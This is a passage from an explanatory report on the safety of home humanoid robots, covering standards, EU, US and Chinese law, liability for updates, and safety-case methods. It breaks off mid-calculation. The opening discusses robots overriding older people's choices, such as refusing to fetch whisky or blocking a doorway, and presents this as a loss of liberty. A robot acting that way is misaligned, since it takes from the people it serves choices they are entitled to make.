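*Granny and the Robots* (2012), by Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey, lists a loss of personal liberty among the ethical risks of robot care for older people. A robot can reduce someone's freedom without touching them, for example by refusing to fetch a bottle of whisky or by telling a daughter that her father went out without his walking frame. A robot that blocks the doorway to stop him from leaving restricts him more directly, and a struggle with it could cause the kind of fall that blocking him was meant to prevent.

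There are good reasons for some of these protections. A man may choose to risk burning himself, but he has no right to risk burning the grandchild on his lap. Dementia can also leave someone unable to judge a particular danger. Yet a person who can no longer manage her medicines may still know whether she wants to walk to the garden. A robot that treats her as incapable of every decision would take away choices she can still make. It probably can't judge reliably by itself which decisions she can make, so the people who know her need to set the rules with her and adjust them as she changes.

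A further problem is that NEO's controls belong to the owner, who may not be the person living with the robot. The owner books the operator, decides which rooms are off limits and chooses whether to share data. If a family buys the robot for an elderly father, the owner may be the daughter who pays the monthly fee. She could let an operator control the robot in his flat while he is in his dressing gown, or look through the cameras herself to check that he has eaten. He may hate this even if she does it out of love. Residents need their own way to refuse a session and keep the robot out of a room, even if someone else pays for it.

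Makers can sometimes reduce a danger without forbidding the activity. A robot could let tea cool for a few minutes, bring it in a cup with a lid, and put it on the table instead of handing it over. The tea would still be warm enough to enjoy, and a spill would do less harm. But 1X would first have to let NEO pick up the cup, and to show that NEO can tell warm tea from scalding tea.

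## Standards and law for a robot that changes after sale

If 1X decides to let NEO carry hot tea, it can send the new policy to every customer's robot overnight. Most product rules were written when machines left the factory in their final form, so they require evidence about the machine as sold. Some are technical standards, voluntary documents in which experts agree on how to make a product safe. Safety laws bind the maker and often rely on standards for the details, while liability law determines who pays after an injury.

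### Risk assessment under ISO 13482

ISO 13482 is the standard that comes closest to covering a home humanoid. The first edition, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), applies to mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry them. It excludes toys, medical devices and robots that travel faster than 20 km/h. The intended users can be of any age or ability, but no complete, internationally recognised set of pain or injury limits for collisions existed when ISO published the standard. ISO wrote that future editions might add figures for children, older people and pregnant women.

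The standard relies heavily on the maker's own risk assessment. The maker describes how people will use the robot, including foreseeable misuse, lists the hazards, and estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be. It then reduces the risks in a set order. If a robot's hand could crush a finger, the maker first looks for a safer design, such as a weaker motor. If that isn't enough, it adds a safeguard, such as a sensor that opens the hand when the force gets too high. Warnings and instructions come last, which matters in a home because a visitor won't have read the manual.

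An assessment covers only the hazards that somebody has thought of. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a more systematic way to look for them. Engineers look for commands that a controller might leave out, give when they are unsafe, give at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or apply for the wrong length of time. For a robot's hand, this would identify failing to let go of a cup, closing before the person's fingers are clear, and holding on too long. According to the survey, STPA can't guarantee a complete analysis.

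A maker that relies on a force limiter also has to show that the limiter rarely fails. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft second edition, bases the required reliability on the severity of the harm, its probability and the chance of avoiding it. It uses performance levels from ISO 13849, a general machinery standard. At level d, the second highest, a safety function must fail dangerously less than once per million hours on average. If 10,000 robots each work two hours a day, they work 7.3 million hours a year, so up to about seven limiters could fail dangerously each year. This figure excludes harm that occurs while the limiter is working correctly, such as when engineers have set the limit too high or the robot hands someone the wrong pill.

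Both editions have a clause on autonomous decisions. The 2014 clause covers hazards from incorrect decisions and actions, while the draft's clause has headings for safe design, safeguards, information for users, and verification. *Embodied AI* (2025), a policy paper, says the standard emphasises reliable sensors, ways of managing uncertainty, and using more than one kind of sensor to check decisions. For the pill, this could mean reading a barcode as well as recognising the box.

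In the draft, the clause on autonomous decisions is about one page long and the clause on robot motion is about eight. Page counts are a crude measure, but one page is hardly enough space to explain how a manufacturer should test a policy that accepts any spoken instruction.

### What the second edition changes

The draft removes the requirements for robots that carry people and adds clauses on cybersecurity, data protection and the use of lifts. Its scope mentions only human safety, whereas the scope of the 2014 edition also included pets and property where appropriate. The draft's list of main changes still doesn't include numbers for frail people. Like the 2014 edition, the draft has a footnote on the need for makers to consider whether the data in some of the standards it cites are relevant to older people and children.

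National standards bodies voted on the draft second edition of ISO 13482 between August and November 2024. *Embodied AI* already cites an "ISO 13482:2025", but in June 2026 ISO still listed the second edition as a final draft in the approval phase. There is no confirmation that ISO has published it since, and this month *Physical AI* still cites the 2014 edition. A maker that claims to meet the new edition today can therefore only be referring to a draft.

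Neither edition applies to robots manufactured before its publication date. A robot built this autumn would therefore remain outside the second edition even if its maker replaced the policy 20 times. No clause heading in the 2024 draft mentions learning or software updates. The introduction says the guidance covers the robot's full life cycle, so a careful maker would repeat the risk assessment whenever an update adds a task or changes how hard the robot can push. But under ISO's companion document on test methods, the maker also chooses the tests and their settings, and may decide that tests outside the document are acceptable.

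In 2020, *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* described the regulatory oversight of domestic robotic assistants as unclear and singled out the learning of new behaviours as a particular challenge. Sárosi's review found that research still lags in adopting the key safety standards, so some of the published experiments that makers might use as evidence don't follow them.

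### Jae-Seong Lee's objection

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, thinks the revision misses the central problem. In an interview with IEEE Spectrum (*Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships*, 2026), he argues that a robot changes what a person does, and the person's response changes what the robot perceives and does next, so safety is not a fixed property of the machine.

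Suppose a robot offers its arm to an older man every time he gets up, and after a few weeks he stops reaching for his walking frame. An update then makes the robot wait until he asks for help. The robot now moves more gently than before and meets every limit on speed and force, but the man reaches for its arm and it isn't there. Testing the robot alone would not have found this hazard, and testing it with a volunteer who had never used it probably wouldn't have either.

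Lee accepts that the standard acknowledges hazards such as unpredictable movement and incorrect autonomous decisions, but he objects that it has no binding criteria, test methods or enforcement for hazards that come from the relationship between robot and person. He also rejects the usual engineering answer of narrowing the operating conditions. Because children, visitors, pets and clutter are normal in a home, he argues that a robot that is safe only in standardised rooms with healthy adults "is not really a domestic humanoid at all".

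He adds that deciding whose way of walking counts as normal and how much risk is acceptable requires value judgements. Older adults are often the main intended users of care robots, but the groups that write the standard don't systematically include them. Lee worries that companies will build these judgements into their products before users have had a chance to question them.

The 2024 draft has a binding annex on the performance of safety functions, and the companion document describes tests, so IEEE Spectrum's introduction to the interview goes too far in claiming that the update sets no limits and proposes no test methods. ISO also cannot enforce anything, because its standards are voluntary. Lee's narrower claim about human-robot relationships is much harder to answer. *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025) makes a related criticism, that the 2014 edition does not appear to cover psychological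 and emotional safety. The draft has a heading for mental stress, but the heading alone doesn't show how a maker would measure it.

### The standards writers' side

Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* describes an ISO group in which the company, a supplier of robot components, takes part. The group tries to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them, because very prescriptive rules could hold back fast-changing control software. A limit on the force on a finger also still makes sense after a software update, whereas a rule about how to train a neural network might be obsolete within a year.

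Carole Franklin directs standards development at A3, an American trade association for automation. In ZDNet Korea's *“휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다”…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, she defends the process as open, transparent and based on consensus. She says companies have to follow standards once customers or regulators ask for certificates, even though standards aren't law. Countries can adopt an ISO standard as their own, so a maker doesn't have to redesign its robot for each market.

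Both accounts concern a newer standard for balancing robots, but their arguments also apply to ISO 13482. The arguments are convincing for harms that an instrument can measure. They don't help much with the man and his walking frame, because nobody yet knows how to test the outcome "the robot must not make people depend on it in unsafe ways."

Franklin also says that ISO reviews its standards at least every five years to reflect changes in technology. But a review can leave a standard unchanged. ISO confirmed the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 in 2020, and the text is now twelve years old. A company that updates its policy every month would produce 60 versions in a five-year review period.

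ISO committees are open to any interested national standards body and to international organisations, so an organisation for older people could take part by either route. But Novanta describes meetings that last several days, with smaller groups working in between. A charity may struggle to pay someone to attend, while a company can pay an engineer. ISO could reduce this imbalance by paying for older people's representatives to take part, or by asking makers to report the results of their tests with people over 80.

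### Why the standard for balancing robots excludes homes

Neither side disputes that robots that fall when they lose power need special rules, which ISO is writing in ISO 25785-1. The committee draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, applies to such robots whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. But it covers only industrial environments, which it defines as workplaces where public access is barred or restricted. A note in the draft refers makers of household robots to standards such as ISO 13482.

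According to Franklin, the group drew this boundary to avoid overlap with existing standards for service robots and driverless industrial trucks. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the text, and they aim to publish it around May 2028. Limiting the scope to workplaces makes their job easier, since they can assume trained adults and an employer who controls access. The most detailed work on falling humanoids therefore excludes homes, where a robot could fall on a baby.

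The draft second edition of ISO 13482 addresses falls under headings for instability while travelling, while carrying loads and after a collision, as well as for power failure and stability control. A maker of home humanoids could also follow ISO 25785-1 voluntarily, but it would have to replace every measure that relies on keeping untrained people out.

*Robotics — Safety requirements*, the working draft of ISO 25874, sets requirements common to industrial and service robots. But it excludes service robots that ISO 13482 covers, so as worded it would add nothing for most home humanoids. It also excludes transporting or lifting people, which is some of the most valuable and dangerous work in care.

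*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), from a study group at the IEEE, an international engineering association, proposes a broader plan. Prather and Keller collected data on more than 160 humanoid models, which weigh 66 kg on average. Because a robot of that size could fall on someone, they conclude that humanoids need an accepted safety standard before anyone deploys them around the public or untrained people. Companies are already taking orders from households, although no such standard exists yet.

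The group's plan covers how to classify humanoids, how to measure their stability and how they interact with people. Under the plan, ASTM would lead on test methods, the IEEE on performance measures and ISO on safety thresholds. In a fall test, for example, ASTM would specify how hard to push the robot, the IEEE how to score its recovery, and ISO the minimum acceptable score.

Classification would help most with updates, provided makers had to reclassify a robot when they updated it. A robot sold to fold laundry might belong to a low-risk class, but an update that lets it help people out of bed would move the same hardware into a higher-risk class, which could trigger new tests. The group also warns that a lifelike shape encourages people to trust a robot too much. An update that only makes the robot sound more confident could increase that risk.

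### European safety law

The main law in the European Union will be the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which is due to apply from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. A maker has to assess the risks, document how the machine meets a list of essential safety requirements, and declare that it does. The maker can do this alone for most machines, but an outside body must examine systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function.

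The regulation's technical annex contains several rules for machines that learn. The risk assessment must cover hazards that the maker can foresee from the way the machine is meant to evolve. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. The machine must also record data on safety-related decisions. These data must be kept for a year, and a log of safety software versions must remain available for five years after each upload.

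These records would be very useful after an accident. The rule about a defined task is harder to apply to a humanoid, because a definition as broad as "help around the house" excludes almost no tasks.

Requiring an outside examination gives makers a reason to keep learning out of their safety functions. A fixed limiter on the hand needs no examination for self-evolving behaviour, even if a neural network decides when to grip. If the limiter relies on a learned detector to recognise a child, the detector becomes part of the safety function. Lawyers can still argue over whether a policy that stays fixed between monthly updates is "self-evolving". If the term covers only robots that learn on their own in the home, most of today's home humanoids would avoid these rules.

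The regulation also defines a "substantial modification" as a physical or digital change that the maker did not plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require new protective measures. A company that makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties. The definition excludes updates the maker planned, so their safety depends on how well the original assessment anticipated them.

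Some home humanoids may fall outside the regulation, which excludes household appliances covered by EU laws on low-voltage or radio equipment. A maker could argue that a robot that folds towels is such an appliance. Since December 2024, the General Product Safety Regulation has applied to consumer product risks that no specialised EU law covers. It requires companies to consider a product's evolving, learning and predictive functions where relevant.

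### The AI Act after the 2026 changes

Until July 2026, a robot maker also had to prepare for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, which include duties on training data, cybersecurity and quality management. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved machinery to a part of the Act in which these duties no longer apply directly. According to EUROGIP, a French organisation that studies occupational risks, a machine maker should not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act.

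The reason, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, was that the two laws might overlap. *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) reports that the European Parliament had wanted to exempt all the regulated product sectors, including toys and medical devices, because extra oversight would duplicate work and costs. The law also delayed the remaining high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for systems that affect fundamental rights and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

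The European Commission has until August 2028 to write AI safeguards into the Machinery Regulation. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises the gap until then and claims that the regulation contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations. The regulation lacks such obligations on training data and bias, but it does have rules on self-evolving behaviour. The missing duties matter in homes too, because a maker that trained a person detector on few images of wheelchair users could meet every rule on logs and still have a robot that fails to detect them.

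The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until EU harmonised standards for the regulation exist, and to take account of the latest science to avoid liability. The draft second edition of ISO 13482 includes an annex that matches its clauses to the regulation's requirements, so it may become one of the harmonised standards.

### Liability for learning and updates in the EU

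The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, deals much more directly with change after sale. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that companies place on the market after that date. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless.

Under the directive, software counts as a product. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the effect of any ability to learn or acquire new features after sale. A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. It loses this defence if the defect comes from an update under its control, or from its failure to provide an update needed for safety. The directive's preamble says that a manufacturer who designs a product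 able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. These presumptions may help a family that can't interpret a robot's neural network more than the definition of a defect does.

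A maker can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may abolish this defence. The argument would be reasonable in the case of the man who stopped using his walking frame, but weak if a robot's hand squeezed too hard.

### American and Chinese rules

The United States has no federal approval process that a home humanoid must pass before sale. The Consumer Product Safety Commission relies largely on voluntary standards and acts when a product turns out to be dangerous. A company must report to the commission within 24 hours of learning of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The commission can seek a recall, and the remedy for a software fault might be another update.

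Injured people can sue under state law. According to the lawyer writing on Mondaq, they can argue that the design was unreasonably dangerous, that the individual robot had a manufacturing fault, or that the maker failed to give adequate warnings. He thinks inadequate warning is perhaps the easiest claim to use at present, because buyers may not know that a robot could misread a command or mistake a child for an adult.

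The Mondaq article also raises the question of what counts as "the design" of a robot whose neural network rewrites itself in the home. The question is easier for robots like Figure's in the 30-home test, which used one fixed policy for each task. After an accident, engineers can load the version that was running onto an identical robot and test it. If a robot learns on its own, its maker would have to save copies of the policy as it changes so that engineers could repeat this test.

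American courts generally judge a product's design as it was when the company sold it, an approach that is hard to apply to an update released two years later. A plaintiff might argue that the update was a new product, that the company was careless in releasing it, or that the company should have warned owners. Many states recognise a duty to warn about dangers discovered after sale. The result may depend on the state and on how the court classifies software.

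China adopted the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 as a recommended national standard, GB/T 36530. Recommended standards in China are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. In February 2026, a committee under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a framework for standards on humanoids and other robots with AI, including a part on safety and ethics. Such a framework sets out which standards experts should write, so it does not yet give makers a test to pass.

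A rule in China's Civil Code suits updates better. If a producer discovers a defect after its product is in circulation, it must promptly take measures such as stopping sales, warning users or recalling the product. If it acts too slowly and the harm gets worse, it is liable for the additional harm. A producer that learns from its own data that a new policy makes the robot grip too hard would have little excuse for waiting until someone complains.

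### An update that tightens the grip

Suppose a company sells a robot that holds cups and jars with 40 N of force. Owners complain about dropped jars, so the company retrains the robot's policy to reduce drops, and the new version grips with 90 N. The company did not intend to change how the robot hands things to people. A week later, a visitor takes a cup from the robot, and its hand closes on her finger and damages the joint. In the Mainz pain tests, the median pain threshold at the pad of the index finger was 58 N, which is between the old and new grip forces.

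Under ISO 13482, the company should have asked whether the update changed the severity of a known hazard. A separate limiter set at 50 N would have prevented the increase, as long as the update did not change it. If the limiter was set at 100 N from the start, the robot had a problem when it was sold, and the update only exposed it. ISO 25785-1 doesn't apply because the accident happened in a home.

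Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, the update is not a substantial modification if the company planned it, but the robot must still meet the safety requirements. If the regulation applies to the robot, its software log should record when the safety software changed. Liability depends more on who changed the grip.

| How the grip became stronger | EU, under the new directive | United States |
|---|---|---|
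| The maker sent an update | The maker can't defend itself by showing that the robot was safe when sold | The visitor can challenge the design, the care taken over the update or the missing warning |
| The robot learned it in the home, as designed | The court considers the robot's ability to learn, and the maker probably remains liable | The claims are similar, but the parties may not be able to reconstruct the policy |
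| The owner installed another company's policy | The other company may be liable, and the maker can argue that the change was outside its control | The maker will blame the alteration, and the visitor can sue the other company too |

The visitor needs the robot's records to prove any of this. Mondaq lists the decision logs, the sensor data and the exact model version as the evidence her lawyers would ask for. The same records may show that the robot filmed her without her consent. If she were a child under 13, the company might also have broken the US rule that requires parents' consent before collecting a child's data. An injury claim could therefore lead to a privacy claim, which gives companies a reason to keep fewer of the recordings that injured people need as evidence.

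She might also sue the owner, perhaps for ignoring a notice about the new grip. According to Mondaq, a homeowner's insurance policy might cover a visitor's injury, but the maker's policy was probably not written for a device that changes its behaviour after sale. If both insurers refuse to pay, she could receive very little even if she wins her case against a small robotics company.

Compensation also comes only after her finger has been injured, and injury reports are a slow way to find such a fault. Suppose the new grip traps a finger once in 100,000 handovers. In 10,000 homes with five handovers a day, it would injure someone every two days on average. A month-long trial of the update in 100 homes would probably produce no injuries. The company's engineers could have found the change in an afternoon by closing the hand on a force gauge.

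## Safety cases: combining the evidence for a learning robot

A safety case links each claim about the robot's safety to the evidence for it. An engineer who wants to change the robot's policy can then see which claims relied on the old version and which tests to repeat before releasing the update. If the change could affect the robot's grip, for example, someone needs to measure the grip force again before release to catch a dangerous grip. Some industries already use safety cases. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration asks makers of infusion pumps, which feed drugs into patients' veins, to submit them. No maker of a home humanoid appears to have published one.

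### A robot that learns to unload a dishwasher

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the arm never moves faster than 0.2 metres per second". Evidence can be a proof, a test result or a service record. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, including the assumptions behind that reasoning.

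Suppose a company wants its 30 kg humanoid to learn to unload dishwashers in customers' homes. Its main claim is that the robot will injure someone less than once per 100,000 hours of work. The robot may operate only when a person has taken out the sharp knives, the dishes have cooled, the floor is dry and no child is in the kitchen. It may learn which cupboard each item belongs in and how to grip it, but not how to move faster or hand things to people.

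The company can't test the main claim directly before sale, so it splits the claim into smaller ones.

| Claim | Main evidence | What remains unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| A blow or squeeze from the arm won't injure an adult | Contact tests at up to 0.2 m/s | Frail adults, and an arm that is holding broken glass |
| The arm never exceeds 0.2 m/s | A proof, and tests with deliberate faults | Cases in which the speed sensor is wrong |
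| The robot stops safely if a child comes in | A benchmark of recorded kitchen scenes | Children hidden behind the open door |
| New grips don't break dishes | A learning trial in test kitchens | Unfamiliar crockery, and chips too small to see |
| The robot won't fall on anyone | Fall tests and simulation | How often it falls in real kitchens |
| It causes less than one injury per 100,000 hours | Field data | The whole claim, until enough robots have worked for long enough |

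The evidence for the first two claims is consistent. The contact model gave a limit of 0.23 metres per second for a 30 kg robot that traps an adult against a worktop, so a cap of 0.2 metres per second leaves a small margin.

The claim about children is harder to support. Suppose the robot's child detector succeeds in all 5,000 test recordings. Its true miss rate could still be as high as 0.06%, at 95% confidence. If a child walks in during 200 unloadings a year in each of 10,000 homes, the robots could fail to detect a child up to 1,200 times a year. Most of those misses would be harmless because the arm is slow, but the company has to make that argument and support it with contact limits for children, which nobody has measured.

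The learning trial has a similar weakness. After 300 unloadings without a breakage, the robot could still break something in 1% of future unloadings, or about once every three months if it unloads the machine daily. A chipped glass can also cut someone hours after the robot has finished.

The company has to divide the robot's total permitted injury rate among the first five claims, because their risks add together. If each claim allowed one injury per 100,000 hours, the robot could cause five in that time. Each claim therefore has a lower limit than the robot as a whole, and needs stronger evidence to show that the limit is met.

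The list may also be incomplete. None of the claims in the table covers an older person who trips over the open dishwasher door. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* reports that critics say safety cases suffer from confirmation bias and handle uncertainty badly. Both problems are serious here because a company that wants to sell a robot will find it easier to collect passed tests than to look for unlisted hazards.

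### Evidence for the parts that learn

The University of York has developed two of the main methods for building a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes six stages for assuring a single learned component. AMLAS focuses on models that engineers train on labelled examples before release, so it suits the dishwasher robot's child detector better than its policy, which changes as the robot learns.

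In the first stage, engineers work out what the whole robot needs from the component, whatever technology they use to build it. The robot might need to detect any child who comes within three metres. In the second stage, they turn this need into a measurable requirement. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a car has to locate pedestrians near a crossing from 50 metres away. To meet this need, the box its neural network draws around a pedestrian must be no more than 10% larger than necessary in any dimension.

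The third stage deals with data, which should be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. For the child detector, this means reliably labelled pictures from the robot's own cameras that show toddlers both crawling and standing, in steam and in clear air. Engineers train and test the model in the fourth stage and verify it separately in the fifth. In the sixth, they install it in the robot, record the errors they expect and show that the robot stays safe despite them. For instance, if a child disappears from view for a few frames behind the dishwasher door, the software can treat the child as still there.

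At every stage, engineers write down an argument as well as the results. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applied AMLAS to automatic emergency braking for pedestrians, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence in the AMLAS process. A company that updates its detector every month could reuse some of this evidence, such as the description of the kitchen, but would have to redo most of the testing.

AMLAS assumes that the safety requirements for the whole robot are correct. If nobody thought of a child climbing onto the open door, engineers could complete all six stages without discovering the problem.

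*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to learning by trial and error. Instead of fixed datasets, engineers prepare plans for training, internal testing and verification. A separate team writes the verification plan and hides it from the developers, which prevents them from tuning the policy to the test and partly guards against confirmation bias.

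The researchers tested the method on a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach its goal in at least 60% of trips, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in no more than 10% of trips. In 500 random trials, it reached the goal in 60.8%, spent an average of 15.5 steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in 5.4%. The verification team then ran 250 trials in which the vehicle started 20 to 30 centimetres from the obstacle. It reached the goal in only 57.6% of these and spent an average of 23.5 steps in unsafe zones, so it missed two of its three targets.

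The targeted trials are a good idea for home robots, which may pass a test in random kitchens and still do badly when somebody is already standing next to them. The random trials don't show that the vehicle met the 60% target, because with 500 trials, a result of 60.8% is compatible with a true success rate of about 57%. Nor does an average of 15.5 steps in unsafe zones show that every trip stayed within 20, since half the trips could have involved one such step and the other half 30. Imrie and colleagues left tests on a physical robot for later.

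### Evidence for the robot in its surroundings

York's second method, SACE, covers the whole machine. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) released the latest version, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, in July. According to the University of York, engineers have to account for the system, its environment and the interactions between everyone and everything in it.

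SACE has eight stages. For the dishwasher robot, engineers would first describe the kitchens, people and tasks, then look for dangerous scenarios, such as a child running in while the robot lifts a stack of plates. They would decide how the robot should behave in each scenario, turn those decisions into safety requirements and show that the design meets them. The remaining stages cover failures inside the robot, situations outside its operating conditions, and verification of the complete system.

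*Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes SACE as a method for settings that are "complex but known". A kitchen is only partly known, because the family can rearrange it, buy a puppy or invite a guest who uses a wheelchair. SACE's stage for situations outside the operating conditions therefore matters more in a home than in most workplaces. When the child runs in, the robot is outside its operating conditions even though it hasn't moved. It can't freeze for long while holding a stack of plates. The company has to show that the robot can put the plates down, stay upright and keep its distance in these conditions, which its safety claim for unloading doesn't cover.

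### A fixed monitor around a changing policy

The company can avoid repeating part of this work by separating the policy, which changes, from a monitor that stays the same. The monitor is a safety filter with its own claims and evidence in the safety case.

*Building Safer Robots* (Woodman, Winfield and colleagues, 2012) describes such a monitor, the Safety Protection System, developed at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. The researchers tested it on a simulated PeopleBot, a wheeled robot, which sorted parts with and without a person's help. The monitor applied 22 rules, seven of which came from a checklist of everyday hazards that the researchers had added to the usual hazard analysis. One rule stopped the robot if its weight changed unexpectedly, as it might if a child climbed on.

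Each rule also takes account of the confidence level of the sensor readings. In one example, the robot slows down if it is carrying something and detects a person with at least 25% confidence. Rules that permit movement require much higher confidence, such as 75%. The robot therefore sometimes slows down when nobody is there, which takes extra time but is safer than failing to slow down near a person.

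To test the monitor, Woodman and colleagues had the control software send a faulty command to drive forward while the robot was standing at a table, and the monitor blocked the movement. In separate tests, they simulated two brief sensor errors and a complete sensor failure, and the monitor detected all three. They conclude that the robot can stay safe even if its control software has faults. A company with a changing policy needs this, but four injected faults can show only that the mechanism works. Even if they were a random sample, four successes would be compatible with a failure rate of over 50%, at 95% confidence.

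The Bristol monitor took 218 milliseconds on average to restrict the robot after a person stepped in front of it. The PeopleBot, moving at 0.15 metres per second, travels about 3 centimetres in that time. Woodman and colleagues warn that the delay could be a problem for a humanoid with fast arms. A hand moving at 1 metre per second would travel 22 centimetres, and NEO's hand at its top speed would travel 1.7 metres. The monitor also stops the robot when it can't determine whether continuing is safe, and stopping is safer for a wheeled robot than for one on two legs.

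Even simple rules are easy to get wrong. As printed in the paper, one rule stops the robot only if an obstacle is close and the sensor is at least 70% confident, so a dead sensor would let the robot drive on. The text and the test results show that the researchers intended the opposite. In Imrie and colleagues' paper, the formal version of the first requirement swaps the codes for "collided" and "reached the goal", so it requires a collision in at least 60% of trips. Both are probably misprints, but a computer would enforce them as written. Someone other than its author should check every rule in a monitor before anyone relies on a proof about it.

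A monitor can also fail together with the policy. If both use the same camera and steam covers the lens, neither will detect the child. Regulators seem well aware of this problem. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop in September 2024 at which six British regulatory and assurance bodies discussed the evidence they expect for autonomous robots. They wanted tests that demonstrate the independence of the AI and safety systems, evidence about failure modes as well as normal operation, proof that operators can intervene, and an explicit list of assumptions.

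The workshop participants wanted a first safety case early in the design, when the company can still compare alternatives. This makes sense for the dishwasher robot because the company can easily add a second camera or a distance sensor for the monitor before it has built the head. Two years later, it might have to recall thousands of robots to make the same change. The workshop dealt with robots that inspect railways, nuclear sites, piers and areas at risk of fire, so the participants could assume trained operators. One example, a robot that photographs radioactive areas, has a separate safety agent that researchers check with mathematical proofs. *ACCESS* (2024) describes a similar design for an underwater vehicle, along with a safety case that engineers revise as the system changes.

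### Rules above the reflexes

In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Michael Fisher and colleagues propose a more detailed separation of an autonomous system into three layers. The reactions layer handles fast control, such as balance and grip. The rules layer contains explicit instructions for foreseen situations. The principles layer handles situations that the rules don't cover or in which they conflict.

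Certifiers can then ask for different evidence about each layer. For the dishwasher robot, they could rely on tests and control theory for the grip, and use software to check every possible sequence of events against a rule such as "never unload while a child is in the kitchen". Principles are harder to check. If a resident faints beside the robot, it has a rule to keep away from people on the floor, but under its principles it might have to put getting help first, perhaps by phoning someone from a safe distance. Tests cannot cover every such case, so certifiers would have to judge whether the principles and their order of priority are sensible.

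The framework applies to home assistants as well as to cars and aircraft. If learning stays in the reactions layer, the company can keep its proofs about the rules when it updates how the robot grips. However, the rules layer usually gets its facts from learned perception, so an update that makes the robot worse at recognising children weakens the rules that protect them, even if the rules themselves are unchanged.

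Fisher and colleagues also distinguish the level of autonomy from its scope. A robot that handles only plastic bowls might work entirely alone, whereas one that also handles knives might need a person nearby. A company that wants to add tasks may therefore have to accept more supervision for a while. They add that certifiers sometimes need to know why a system acted as well as what it did. If the robot unloaded glasses next to a toddler, it may have failed to detect him, or detected him and given the rule too little weight. Engineers would need to fix the perception in the first case and the rules in the second.

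Some rules for a home robot concern manners and dignity. Researchers in York and elsewhere have developed SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules to express them. In one example, a care robot must open the curtains when the resident asks. If she is undressed, it refuses and explains why, unless she is very distressed, in which case it opens them. Experts in law, ethics and care can write and discuss rules in this form, and software then translates them into a formal language and checks them for conflicts.

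Suppose a family tells the robot to bring the grandfather a glass within a minute of his asking, and never to handle glass while a child is in the kitchen. The software would find that the robot can't obey both rules if he asks while his grandson is in the kitchen. The family can then add an exception, such as letting the robot bring a plastic cup instead. This check is valuable because the family learns of the conflict before anyone asks for a glass. But it shows only that the rules are consistent, not that they are right or that the robot can tell a very distressed person from one who is mildly annoyed.

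### When the robot learns a task that nobody assessed

All of these methods work best when engineers know the task in advance. In *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014) considered factory robots that learn new tasks from the people who work beside them. They pointed out that ISO/TS 15066, then still in preparation, required the hardware, software, workplace and task to be final before the risk assessment. If a worker can teach the robot a new task, someone has to assess both the task and the lesson, during which the worker stands next to the robot.

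A safe demonstration doesn't guarantee that the robot will learn a safe movement. Eder and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot learned from a person how to swing a pendulum upright. The robot's hand moved quite differently from the person's because the robot held the pendulum differently. Similarly, a father showing a robot how to move a wine glass from a rack to a shelf may turn his wrist to keep the rim away from his daughter. The robot could learn to put the glass on the same shelf but move the rim close to her face on the way.

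One proposal is to move part of the assessment to the moment when the robot acts, an idea that the computer scientist John Rushby calls just-in-time certification. A monitor checks the movement the robot is about to make against a formal model of the safety requirements, so it doesn't have to examine the enormous number of other movements the robot could make. Software might even generate a new monitor for each new task.

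This would let the dishwasher robot try a new grip without waiting for an engineer. But it works only for requirements somebody has expressed formally, and a monitor that software has just generated has no operating history. Eder and colleagues wrote their position paper to stimulate research, and it does not present a tested method. The Bristol researchers also left open how a robot could learn to change its own safety rules without creating a new danger.

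### How many hours without an injury

The last claim in the dishwasher case depends on field data, and rare injuries require a great deal of it. Suppose the robot injures people at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and one injury doesn't make another more likely. The probability of seeing none in n hours is

P(no injuries) = e^(−λn)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05,

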